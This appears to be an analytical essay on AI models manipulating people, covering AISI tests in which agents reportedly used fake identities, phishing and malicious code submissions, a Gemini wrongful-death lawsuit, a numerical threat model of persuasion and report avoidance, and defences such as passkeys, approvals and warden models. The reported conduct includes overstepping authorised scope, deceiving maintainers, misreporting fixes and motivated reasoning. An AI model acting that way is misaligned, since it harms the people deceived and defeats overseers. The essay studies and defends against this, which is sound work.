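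According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the agent wrote to the maintainers posing as a human contributor. An outside developer tested some of its code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then invented a second person, who vouched for the change by email and in the public discussion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing for approval when the run reached its text limit.

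The second identity provided social proof, and the pretext matched the recipient's usual work, since maintainers often review strangers' contributions. But maintainers also expect to find faults in those contributions, and unlike the worker in 2023, this one had a warning from someone the agent didn't control.

The Record reports that the agent also sent phishing emails to real developers. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

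AISI has transcripts of everything the agent did, including its written reasoning, so this case is much better documented than most. The transcripts can't show how the maintainer weighed the messages, or whether the second identity would have worked without the outside developer's warning.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the test.

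AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Such behaviour can go unnoticed for some time. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed in October that a Claude model in a different test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

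### Whether the agent thought the people were real

If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its deception would be closer to bluffing in a game than to lying to a stranger. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

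Anthropic investigated by replaying the run. A replay starts the model partway through the recorded run, with everything before that point as its context, and lets it continue without real internet access. Researchers can edit the record first to see which facts change what the model does. Anthropic edited the model's reasoning in the early replays to note that its actions might harm real people, and edited the transcript in the later ones to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

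| Start of the replay | What Anthropic counted | Record unchanged | Record edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Replays in which the model began the attack | 83% | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Replays in which it stopped on its own | 2% | 5% |

A thought about real victims made a large difference before the attack began, but similar information made almost none once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" is responsible. This momentum may arise because a language model continues the text in front of it, and by the later stages much of that text showed an attacker at work.

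The replays all came from one exceptional run, so 83% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 would attack when given a new task. In the longer replays, a Claude model simulated the responses of websites and other tools, which may have made those replays less realistic.

AISI researchers built simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

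According to Bot Mutiny's summary of AISI's findings, Mythos 5 often gave incorrect reasons for thinking that its target was simulated, but never gave incorrect reasons for thinking it was real. If the model had been honestly confused, it should have made some mistakes of both kinds, though perhaps not equally many, since it knew it had started in an exercise. AISI says the pattern could indicate "motivated reasoning", but that confirming this would take further experiments and information about the model's training.

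Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI points out that the newer models also remarked more often that they were in an evaluation, which may be why they behaved well. METR is carrying out an independent review.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before its release, again with the filters off. This time, language models simulated the whole setting, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

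*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a completed attack. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-6 Astra used fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were part of the task, the model still occasionally completed an attack.

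A language model played the developers, and a simulated developer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, so these figures don't measure how often real developers would comply. They do show that the model will try to deceive people in this kind of task, but this finding may not fully carry over to real settings. The main limitation AISI names is that the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation.

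GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In an office, the request might go to a person who approves nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

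The agents in these tests had a task, and they tried to deceive people who hadn't chosen to use them. A lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot concerns someone who chose to use it.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked in his father's debt relief business. In August 2025 he began using Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. He died by suicide on 2 October. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in a federal court in California for wrongful death and product liability.

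Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes a family's allegations that Gemini's tone changed after the man started using its voice-based version. It allegedly adopted a persona he had never requested, spoke as though it were influencing real events, and called him its husband. By late September, according to the suit, he was following its commands to carry out "missions" to free it. On 29 September he allegedly went to a storage area near Miami International Airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, with instructions to leave no witnesses. No truck came. He attempted other assignments over the next few days, according to the suit.

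If this account is right, he did something demanding, strange and dangerous that most people would refuse to do. But *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, he had come to believe that Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near the airport. To someone who believed that, going there could look like the obvious next step. A pretext can therefore fit a person's beliefs as well as their job, and a chatbot that talks with someone for weeks can help build those beliefs.

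Google says that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It says it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models generally perform well in such conversations but "are not perfect". Google's reply and the family's account could both be true. According to the family, he already thought he was talking to an AI, so a reminder of that would not have contradicted what he believed.

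The press accounts date from the week of the filing, when Google was still reviewing the claims and no court had tested them. The complaint presents one side's case, and its short extracts from the conversations can't show who introduced each idea. O'Brien reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, didn't know whether the most alarming conversations had been flagged to Google's human reviewers.

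### Spiral personas

In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, Adele Lopez described a milder and more widespread pattern. She collected posts, mostly from Reddit, by people whose chatbots had taken on a named persona that often talked about spirals, recursion and awakening. Most of the early cases involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of that year.

Many of these users then did things that helped the persona spread. They posted prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and texts meant to preserve their own chatbot's persona or to enter the training data of later models. Some started online communities or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez called such personas parasitic, and noticed that many of the users had an interest in mysticism, a history of mental illness, or heavy drug use.

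The users' actions are well documented because they were public posts. It's much less clear that any persona sought to spread. Lopez could find only personas whose users had posted about them, so her collection would consist of personas that spread even if most did not. Similarly, chain letters that get people to copy them become common, although no letter has an aim. Public posts also don't show how many people encountered such a persona and simply ended the conversation.

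### Goal, role-play or flattery

The models in these cases may have been pursuing a goal, playing a role, or flattering people who were vulnerable to it. These explanations lead to different predictions. A model pursuing a goal should try another method when the first one fails. A model playing a role should act as its character would, and change its behavior when the scene changes. A flattering model should follow the user's lead and back off when the user objects.

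The July incident looks most like the pursuit of a goal, because the agent changed its methods, disguised what it had done, and kept going after a refusal. But AISI had given it that goal as part of the task. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warns that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI scheming research company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers chose routes that their operators hadn't authorised. Both seem to be right, since the agent came up with the deception itself while pursuing the goal it was given.

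Training can also give a model a more general tendency to put task success first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model would take long sequences of potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task. This tendency would carry over between tasks, which makes it more like a goal of the model's own than an instruction to break into one test network. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its real training environments contributed to that summer's incidents.

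The early replays give the role-play reading some support, since Mythos 5 attacked much less often once its reasoning mentioned real people. Anthropic leaned towards this reading at first, saying in July that its models had attacked real systems in three other tests because they believed the systems were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

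Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence piece by piece, without the preceding story, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. It stopped when they gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet, so its beliefs about what was real still affected its behaviour. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of these incidents.

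Flattery explains the spiral conversations fairly well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A user who hoped to meet an awakened mind would probably have rewarded a chatbot for sounding like one.

The Gavalas case is harder to classify. The alleged conversations resemble a role-play that one participant took literally. If he never asked for the persona, as claimed, simple flattery is a less likely explanation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026), the suit also alleges that Google designed Gemini never to "break character" so that emotional dependency would keep users engaged, which would make the aim Google's rather than the model's.

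A full log would help distinguish between these readings. If Gemini proposed the airport and kept returning to it when he changed the subject, a goal would be the more likely explanation. If it mostly developed ideas that he had brought up, flattery or role-play would be more likely. Researchers could also replay the conversation with a simulated user who objects to the missions, to see whether the model drops them.

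### The risk to the person

Whichever reading is correct, the person sees the same text. Suppose three assistants tell the employee, in identical words, to open her folder to the whole company. The first learned in training to favour open folders, the second is playing an IT technician because she addressed it as one, and the third is responding to signs that she wants a quick fix. Whether she opens the folder depends on the wording, how much she trusts the assistant and whether she checks with anyone. If she does open it, the salary spreadsheet is exposed in all three cases.

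Even if Mythos 5 had sincerely believed the project was part of a simulation, its emails would still have reached a real maintainer, and approving the change would still have put malicious code into real software.

The readings differ in how often such messages would appear and who would receive them. Flattery would mostly endanger people who already lean towards the harmful act, while a model with a goal could approach anyone useful to it. The readings also differ in what happens after a refusal. If the employee objects that the folder might contain private files, a flattering assistant will probably agree with her. An assistant that favours open folders may reassure her or raise the suggestion again next week, and if it has an email account, it can write to her colleague instead.

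## A threat model with numbers

Suppose a model favours an outcome that any one of several employees could bring about, such as opening the folder. We can estimate the chance that the model succeeds and the chance that someone reports it from three numbers: N, the number of people the model asks; p, the chance that a given person complies; and r, the chance that a given person reports the request.

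The results all apply only if the model makes the request. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a deployed assistant would do so to pursue a goal of its own, so these figures aren't forecasts.

### Asking more people

If each of N people complies with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one complies with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each person independently reports the request with probability r, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − r)^N.

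In the university log that Hydari and colleagues analysed, the rate of clicking on a phishing email was p = 12.47% and the rate of reporting one was r = 5.62%. Multiplying the chance that somebody complies by the chance that nobody reports gives the chance of both, if the two are independent.

| People asked | At least one complies | Nobody reports | Someone complies and nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
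| 1 | 12.5% | 94.4% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 56.1% | 41.3% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 31.4% | 29.3% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Asking fifty people makes both success and a report nearly certain. An attacker who needs to avoid any report does best by asking nine people, which succeeds without a report 41.5% of the time. The last column is calculated as if whether a person clicks is unrelated to whether they report, but this assumption makes little difference. If nobody did both, the figure for ten people would be 42.5%.

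Lohn and Jackson (2022) used the same formulas in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* to examine how AI might change phishing, adding a chance that software flags each message. In their baseline, 3% of recipients click, 1.5% report the message, and software flags 1% of messages. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in undetected. If AI writes well enough to raise clicks to 30% and lower reports to 0.5%, the attacker does best by sending nine messages, which gives an 84% chance. Software that flagged 25% of these messages would bring the chance back down to 28%. Lohn and Jackson chose the inputs to show how they affect the outcome, so the percentages are illustrative.

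In their model, any report defeats the attacker because defenders can use one reported message to find all the others. That is too optimistic if the harm happens quickly. If an employee opens the folder and someone copies the salary spreadsheet within minutes, a report an hour later won't undo it. In such cases, the chance that at least one person complies is the better measure of risk.

The chance of a report also depends on whom the attacker asks. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, people who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while staff who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. At those rates, the chance that nobody reports is 8.3% when the attacker asks ten people from the first group and 45.4% when the attacker asks ten from the second.

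A small reduction in p does little to protect an organisation that faces many requests. Suppose training lowers p by 2 percentage points, slightly more than the benefit at UC San Diego Health. The chance that at least one of fifty people complies falls from 99.9% to 99.6%, and for ten people it falls from 73.6% to 66.9%. The organisation would have to reduce p to about 1.4% to bring the chance for fifty people down to one half.

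This is a fair way to judge training only if one compliant person is enough. If each open folder causes separate damage, the number of people who comply matters more. The same training reduces the expected number among fifty from 6.2 to 5.2, which would reduce the damage by about a sixth and may well be worthwhile.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful when everyone receives the same message, because some messages work far better than others. Suppose half of all messages persuade 2% of people and the other half persuade 23%. The average is still about 12.5%, but the chance that at least one of ten people complies falls from 73.6% to 55.5%, and for fifty people it falls from 99.9% to 81.8%. Sending a weak message to more people doesn't help as much as the simple formula implies. An assistant that writes a different answer for each user depends less on any one wording, which is roughly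 the case Lohn and Jackson had in mind when they assumed independence.

### Asking the same person again

Lasting differences between people affect a model's chance of success when it asks one person repeatedly, because someone who has refused once is more likely than average to refuse again. They don't affect it when the model asks N different people chosen at random.

If each request had a 12.47% chance of success and two requests to the same person were independent, at least one would succeed 23.4% of the time. In the university's log, however, the click rate for the next email was 9.25% after no click and 20.04% after a click. The chance of at least one success in two requests is therefore 12.47% + 87.53% × 9.25%, or 20.6%. The 20.04% rate is left out because it applies only to people who have already complied once.

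Lasting differences explain less than half of the gap between 23.4% and 20.6%. The two follow-up rates imply that people clicked on about 10.6% of later emails, compared with 12.47% of all emails. This lower rate alone would reduce 23.4% to 21.7%, which accounts for more than half of the gap.

The longer experiment by Lain and colleagues gives a similar result. At a click rate of 5.67% per email, 37.3% of employees would click at least once in eight emails if the clicks were independent, but only 32.1% did. Allowing for the warnings that two thirds of employees saw lowers the prediction to 35.4%. The remaining gap of about three points is due to lasting differences between employees and anything else that made the clicks less independent.

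The gap widens with more requests. In the invented workforce from earlier, 100 of 1,000 employees have a 40% chance of clicking and the rest have a 9% chance. Asking ten random employees once each gets at least one click 72.5% of the time, while asking one random employee ten times does so 64.9% of the time.

An attacker who keeps records can exploit these differences. At the university's rates, emailing ten people who clicked last time has an 89.3% chance of getting at least one click, compared with 62.1% for ten people who didn't click. The records also help the attacker avoid reports, because past reporters are about ten times as likely as everyone else to report the next email. If the attacker emails ten people who didn't report last time, there is a 65.7% chance that nobody reports it. Replacing one of them with a past reporter lowers this to 39.3%.

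### Plans that need several people

Some outcomes require several people to act. For example, one might create an account, another give it access and a third approve a transfer. If the model can ask only one person at each step, the success rates multiply. At 12.47% per step, a two-step plan works 1.6% of the time and a three-step plan works 0.19% of the time.

A plan is much more likely to succeed if several people could perform each step. With ten candidates per step, each step succeeds 73.6% of the time, and all three succeed 39.9% of the time. But if all thirty people receive requests, the chance that nobody reports is only 17.6%, so the plan succeeds unreported about 7% of the time.

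Small reductions in compliance help more here. Lowering p by 2 points reduces the three-step plan's chance of success from 39.9% to 30.0% with ten candidates per step. With one candidate per step, it reduces the chance by about 41% in relative terms.

These figures also assume the steps are independent. The later steps will be easier than calculated if the second employee goes along because the first has already done so, and harder if the second employee asks the first why the account exists.

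Criminals already run attacks in sequence, by taking over one employee's email account and using it to phish colleagues. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) found that the median attacker took over one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the most efficient attacker took over one for every 26. At the median rate, an attacker who contacts 542 people takes over at least one new account about 63% of the time. Two such steps in a row both succeed about 40% of the time and involve more than a thousand people. Using a real colleague's account may have added little trust in many cases, because 63 of the hijacked accounts wrote to a wide range of people who mostly had no close connection with the account's owner.

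### Whether phishing rates apply to an assistant

The phishing rate probably underestimates how often users follow routine advice, because they chose the assistant, trust it at least somewhat, and have asked it what to do.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice, although the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about them and 73.6% when it didn't.

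If p were 75.6%, a plan with three steps and one candidate per step would work 43% of the time instead of 0.19%. But the figure is self-reported, and people may have counted things they would have done anyway. In a control group that talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The gap between the groups, about 16 points, is a better estimate of what the personal advice added.

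High stakes didn't deter people much from following advice. More than 60% said they had followed advice that a language model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. This is some evidence that people follow an assistant in serious matters as well as small ones. However, the researchers filtered out harmful advice, and people had asked for help with problems they wanted to solve, so the result doesn't extend to advice that serves somebody else.

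A model with a goal has to change what people do, which can be hard even when most of them follow its advice. If 80% of employees would have opened the folder anyway, a slanted recommendation can add at most 20 percentage points. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this influence by giving each of 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for investing a hypothetical pension. About 81% revised their original choice, but people still gave that choice a good deal of weight, and only about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

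In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured influence on a real but minor choice. They let 2,012 regular readers each pick an ebook to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
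| Chatbot told to promote them subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, without labels | 61.2% |

Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still raised the rate by 13.8 points over the neutral chatbot. Only 14.6% of those users noticed any bias when the researchers asked afterwards. People had little reason to resist, since they were choosing among books they might enjoy and paid nothing.

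A click rate overestimates how often people will do things that demand more of them. At the university, people submitted credentials much less often than they clicked, and real account takeovers are far rarer still.

| Act | Rate per person | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link | 12.47% | 73.6% | 99.9% |
| Submitting credentials | 2.99% | 26.2% | 78.1% |
| Losing an account to the median attacker | 0.18% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

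The last row depends on compliance, but also on whether people saw the email, whether security software blocked it, and whether the attacker used the stolen password. It is still a good reason not to count every click as a completed attack.

When a model makes the request, people also seem less willing to do things that take their own money or effort. In the first of the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that raised signing by 12.8 points also made people 11.3 points more likely to let the petition's organisation keep money they had raised, which cost them nothing. But the share of their own bonus that people gave away rose by only 4.9 points, about 8 pence, and they made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that allowed up to 100. The measures are in different units, so we can't calculate a conversion rate from them, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe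 all the acts as relatively low-cost.

In the lottery experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than a human adviser but gave no more to charity. That doesn't mean they resisted the AI's influence, even though the result looks like further evidence that trust doesn't produce action.

 

The model mostly didn't push users toward its own choice. When asked directly how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation it adapted to the user and suggested donating an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. It also affirmed the inclinations of 87% of users. A model with a firm aim might behave quite differently.

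Users should also comply less often with requests outside an assistant's normal role. An employee who follows its advice about folder settings may balk if it asks for her password or tells her to carry a laptop to a car park. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study were suspicious of emailed requests for passwords, but nobody seems to have measured how often users comply when their own assistant asks.

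Using one value of p for assistants would therefore be wrong. A value above the click rate seems reasonable for ordinary advice that the user requested, and a value below it for requests that are strange or require a lot from the user.

The report rate is more likely to be lower in every case, because each user sees only one conversation and may have no reason to think anything is wrong. Suppose, as a guess, that one user in a thousand reports a request. The chance that none of fifty people reports then rises from 5.5% to 95.1%. The best number of people to ask rises from nine to 37, and the chance of an unreported success rises from 41.5% to 95.7%. This change in r matters far more than any plausible effect of training on p.

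### Four scenarios

The same formulas give very different results depending on what the model needs people to do.

| Scenario | Compliance needed | Cost of the act to the person | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many users, each nudged slightly | A small shift in the average choice | Very low | Each act looks normal, and only combined records show a pattern |
| One user with special access | Yes from one of very few people | Low if it looks routine, high if it goes wrong | Audit logs record the act under the user's name |
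| One vulnerable user over months | Yes from one person, perhaps to something extreme | Very high | The provider may have the full conversation, while family see only changes in behaviour |
| A paid worker | Yes from anyone who sees the task | Time and possible legal risk, offset by pay | The listing and payment leave records, but the purpose may be hidden |

Nudging many users requires the least from each of them. If 10,000 employees a month ask an assistant how to share a folder, and slanted advice changes the choice of one in a hundred, 100 more folders end up open each month. The ebook experiment measured a much larger shift, 13.8 points, but people were choosing between books, and the model had been instructed to promote some of them. The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, and so is the assumption that a model would slant its advice the same way every time.

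Some users would probably complain. If 14.6% notice a bias and one in a hundred of those reports it, the chance that nobody reports it is 23% among 1,000 users and practically zero among 10,000. But a single complaint about folder advice would look like an ordinary product fault, so the formula for reports overstates the chance of discovery here. Someone would have to connect many small complaints to discover the bias.

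With one specially placed user, the result depends almost entirely on p. Suppose three administrators can make a particular change and the assistant advises each of them once. The chance that at least one complies is 8.7% at the university's rate for credentials, 32.9% at its click rate, and 98.5% at the rate at which people said they followed personal advice. None of these rates comes from a study of administrators receiving advice from an assistant. The closest measurement may be the study in which about 86% of paid testers approved a coding agent's dangerous command, though they had nothing of their own to lose.

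The formula is least reliable for a vulnerable user over months. A person with an independent 1% chance of complying each day would have a 59.5% chance of complying at least once in 90 days. But the 1% could also be an average across users, where one in fifty has a 50% chance each day and the other forty-nine would never comply. A randomly chosen user would then have only a 2% chance of complying within 90 days. Measuring the compliance rate on the first day wouldn't distinguish these cases.

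Long conversations might also lead someone to comply who would otherwise have refused, as Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges happened to him. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens, if it does, or in how many users. Luettgau and colleagues studied single conversations in a general sample rather than intensive use or use in a crisis, partly for ethical reasons. So the daily rate, its growth and the share of users at risk are guesses. A model that needed one particular person to do something extreme would probably fail, but among ten million users, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per user would happen about ten times on average.

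A paid worker is the easiest person to find if the model is an agent that can post tasks and pay for them. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, 22% of people who viewed the task ran an unknown program for one cent. At that rate, there is a 91.7% chance that at least one of ten viewers will run it, and a plan with three such steps would succeed 77% of the time. On RentAHuman, the request to create email accounts drew about one application for every ten views, although one person may have viewed the listing several times.

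Those rates come from small online tasks. We can only guess how many workers would refuse a physical task that looked suspicious, or how often an agent would post one without its owner's approval. Splitting the task into harmless-looking parts could keep compliance high at every step.

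## Defences and what each one can catch

Training that lowers compliance by a percentage point or two does little for an organisation where any one of fifty people could do the damage. Security teams have had the same problem with phishing for years. Their best answer has been to make falling for a deception harmless, so spotting it matters much less.

### Logins that a deceived person can't give away

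On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received a text message in less than a minute. It linked to a copy of the company's login page, at a web address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent each password to the attacker as soon as someone entered it, then asked for a one-time code. At many companies, the attacker could have logged in with the password and code before the code expired. Cloudflare (2022) reports that three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in with them and failed, because Cloudflare's systems also require a physical security key.

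A security key holds a different secret for each website where its owner has registered it. When the owner logs in, the website sends a random number, and the key signs it with that site's secret. The browser lets the key use only the secret that belongs to the current web address. A fake page has a different address, so the key can't produce a signature that the real site would accept, however convincing the page looks. The owner never sees the secret, so they can't type it into a form or read it out over the phone. Passkeys work the same way, but usually keep the secret on a phone or computer.

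Cloudflare sells security products, so it had a reason to publicise this story. But its records showed login attempts that used the right password and failed at the security key step, which is direct evidence that the mechanism worked. Twilio, which suffered a very similar attack at about the same time, disclosed a breach.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now recommends passkeys wherever a service supports them (*Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, 2026). It had earlier wanted faster progress before it could recommend them with confidence. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reports that the NCSC found older forms of two-step login, including one-time codes and approval prompts on a phone, are all "inherently phishable".

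A security key protects only the login. The employee with the shared folder logs in to the real site with her own key, then uses the site's real menu to open the folder to everyone.

Security keys have no exact equivalent for an assistant's advice. A browser can tell a real login page from a fake one by its address alone, so a key almost never blocks a legitimate login. No similar check can separate good advice from bad, because sharing a file with "anyone in the company" is right for the canteen menu but wrong for salaries. The nearest equivalent is a restriction on the action itself, which applies whatever the employee has come to believe.

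### Limits on what one person can change

The company could allow only a folder's owner to widen access to it. The employee would then follow the assistant's steps and find the option greyed out. The company could also make wider access expire after a week, which would limit the damage from any mistake. It could block company-wide sharing of files marked confidential, but that would probably have failed here, because someone left the salary spreadsheet in the folder two years ago and may never have marked it.

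An organisation can require a second person to approve rare, high-stakes acts. In a 2024 security plan, Anthropic said that employees who needed access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would have to confirm on a hardware device, give a justification and get approval for temporary access. If a model persuaded one employee to copy its weights, the approver would still have to agree.

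If a second person must also approve a request and decides independently, the chance that the request succeeds falls from 12.5% to 1.6% at the university's click rate. But people who approve requests all day may be much easier to get past. About 86% of the testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents approved a dangerous command, and an approver like them would reduce the chance only to 10.8%. Approval therefore works best when requests are rare enough for someone to read them.

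The second person also needs to check the request through a channel that its sender doesn't control. If the second person asks the same assistant whether the change is safe, it will probably repeat its advice. The software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code had a warning from an outside developer, which the agent couldn't edit.

For the shared folder, the natural second person is its owner, who would get a request to open it to four thousand people and could look inside first. The owner wouldn't need to know that a model had suggested the change, or why. The check therefore also covers honest errors and requests from criminals, which is a large advantage over defences that depend on recognising manipulation. The check's main weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance which acts need approval, and a model could recommend a series of smaller changes that don't require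 it.

### Reports and pooled records

Cloudflare's employees began reporting the attacker's text messages within about a minute. After three minutes, the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site, and after nine it had warned all staff. More than 90% of the reports the team receives turn out to be harmless, but the company encourages them anyway, and it didn't reprimand the three people who entered their passwords.

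This worked quickly because everyone had received the same message. Assistants can have a reporting channel too, and Anthropic gives users an email address for safety problems, but the employee with the folder had no complaint to send.

Her employer could find the problem without a complaint by counting what people do after they ask the assistant for help. Suppose 10,000 employees a month ask it about sharing, and 1,000 of them then open a folder to the whole company. After an update to the model, the number rises to 1,100. Each conversation looks normal, but chance alone would produce a rise that large only about 1% of the time. The cause might still be something ordinary, such as a reorganisation. To rule that out, the employer could give the old and new versions to randomly chosen halves of the staff for a few months and compare how often each half opens folders to the whole company.

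This defence only requires counting settings, so nobody has to read a conversation. It would miss a bias that both versions share, and it would be useless against a model that needs only one administrator to act once.

### Warnings and labels

Labelling text as machine-written did not make it less persuasive in the survey about political messages. Disclosing the machine's aim helped a little in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but someone has to know the aim to disclose it.

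Most participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study said they had followed a chatbot's advice despite a general warning to be careful. The banners that reduced clicks on phishing emails worked better, but they appeared only above suspicious messages. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside all advice, good or bad.

A warning about the act might work better. If the sharing menu had shown the employee that she was about to give four thousand people access to a file called "salaries", she would have learned the one fact she was missing. But if the warning appeared every time anyone shared anything, people would probably learn to click through it, as Claude Code's users seem to have done with permission prompts.

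### A second model that advises the user

A more selective warning could come from a second model that follows the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests such a model, called a warden. After each message from the assistant, the warden reads the conversation and either stays silent or sends the user a private note with a risk level, a short explanation and one thing to do. The warden can't block or change the assistant's messages, and the user can ignore its notes.

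The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave each of them four decisions to discuss with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to pitch, and how much access to give a coding assistant. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four, such as selling a fund with high fees, and simply helped in the other two. About half of the participants were randomly assigned a warden. The AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

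Wachowiak and colleagues also ran over 16,000 simulated conversations across 14 situations, with language models playing the users.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal achieved, no warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| Hidden goal achieved, with warden | 30.4% | 12.3% |
| Fall in good decisions when the AI was honest | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

Among people, the warden reduced the AI's success by 38 to 45 points in three of the decisions. In hiring, it reduced success by 19 points, which was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 people for each decision, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

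In the simulations, a warden no more capable than the user it protected did nearly as well as one that matched the adversary. The weaker warden allowed 13.5% of attempts to succeed, and the stronger one allowed 10.8%. This is encouraging because a company may not have a trusted model as capable as the one it is worried about. The adversary succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk than when it could explain the risk in a full note. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these results need to be tested with people.

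The main drawback is false alarms. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged honest discussion of the candidates' weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people to avoid risk, which lowered their returns. Some other false alarms did little harm. When the warden flagged an honest request for a folder, people typically offered a single file or pasted in the text instead.

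False alarms matter more outside the study, where far fewer than half of conversations will involve a hidden goal. At a rate of one in a thousand, the results from people suggest that a warden would prevent about 0.35 bad decisions per thousand conversations and spoil about 86 good ones. It would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did about 245 times as much harm as a spoiled good one. If the two were equally harmful, about 20% of conversations would need a hidden goal for the warden to break even. The 8.6-point loss is imprecise because it comes from only about 120 honest conversations in each group, but the conclusion would hold even if the loss were much smaller. A warden makes more sense for a bank transfer or a change to administrator rights than for every chat.

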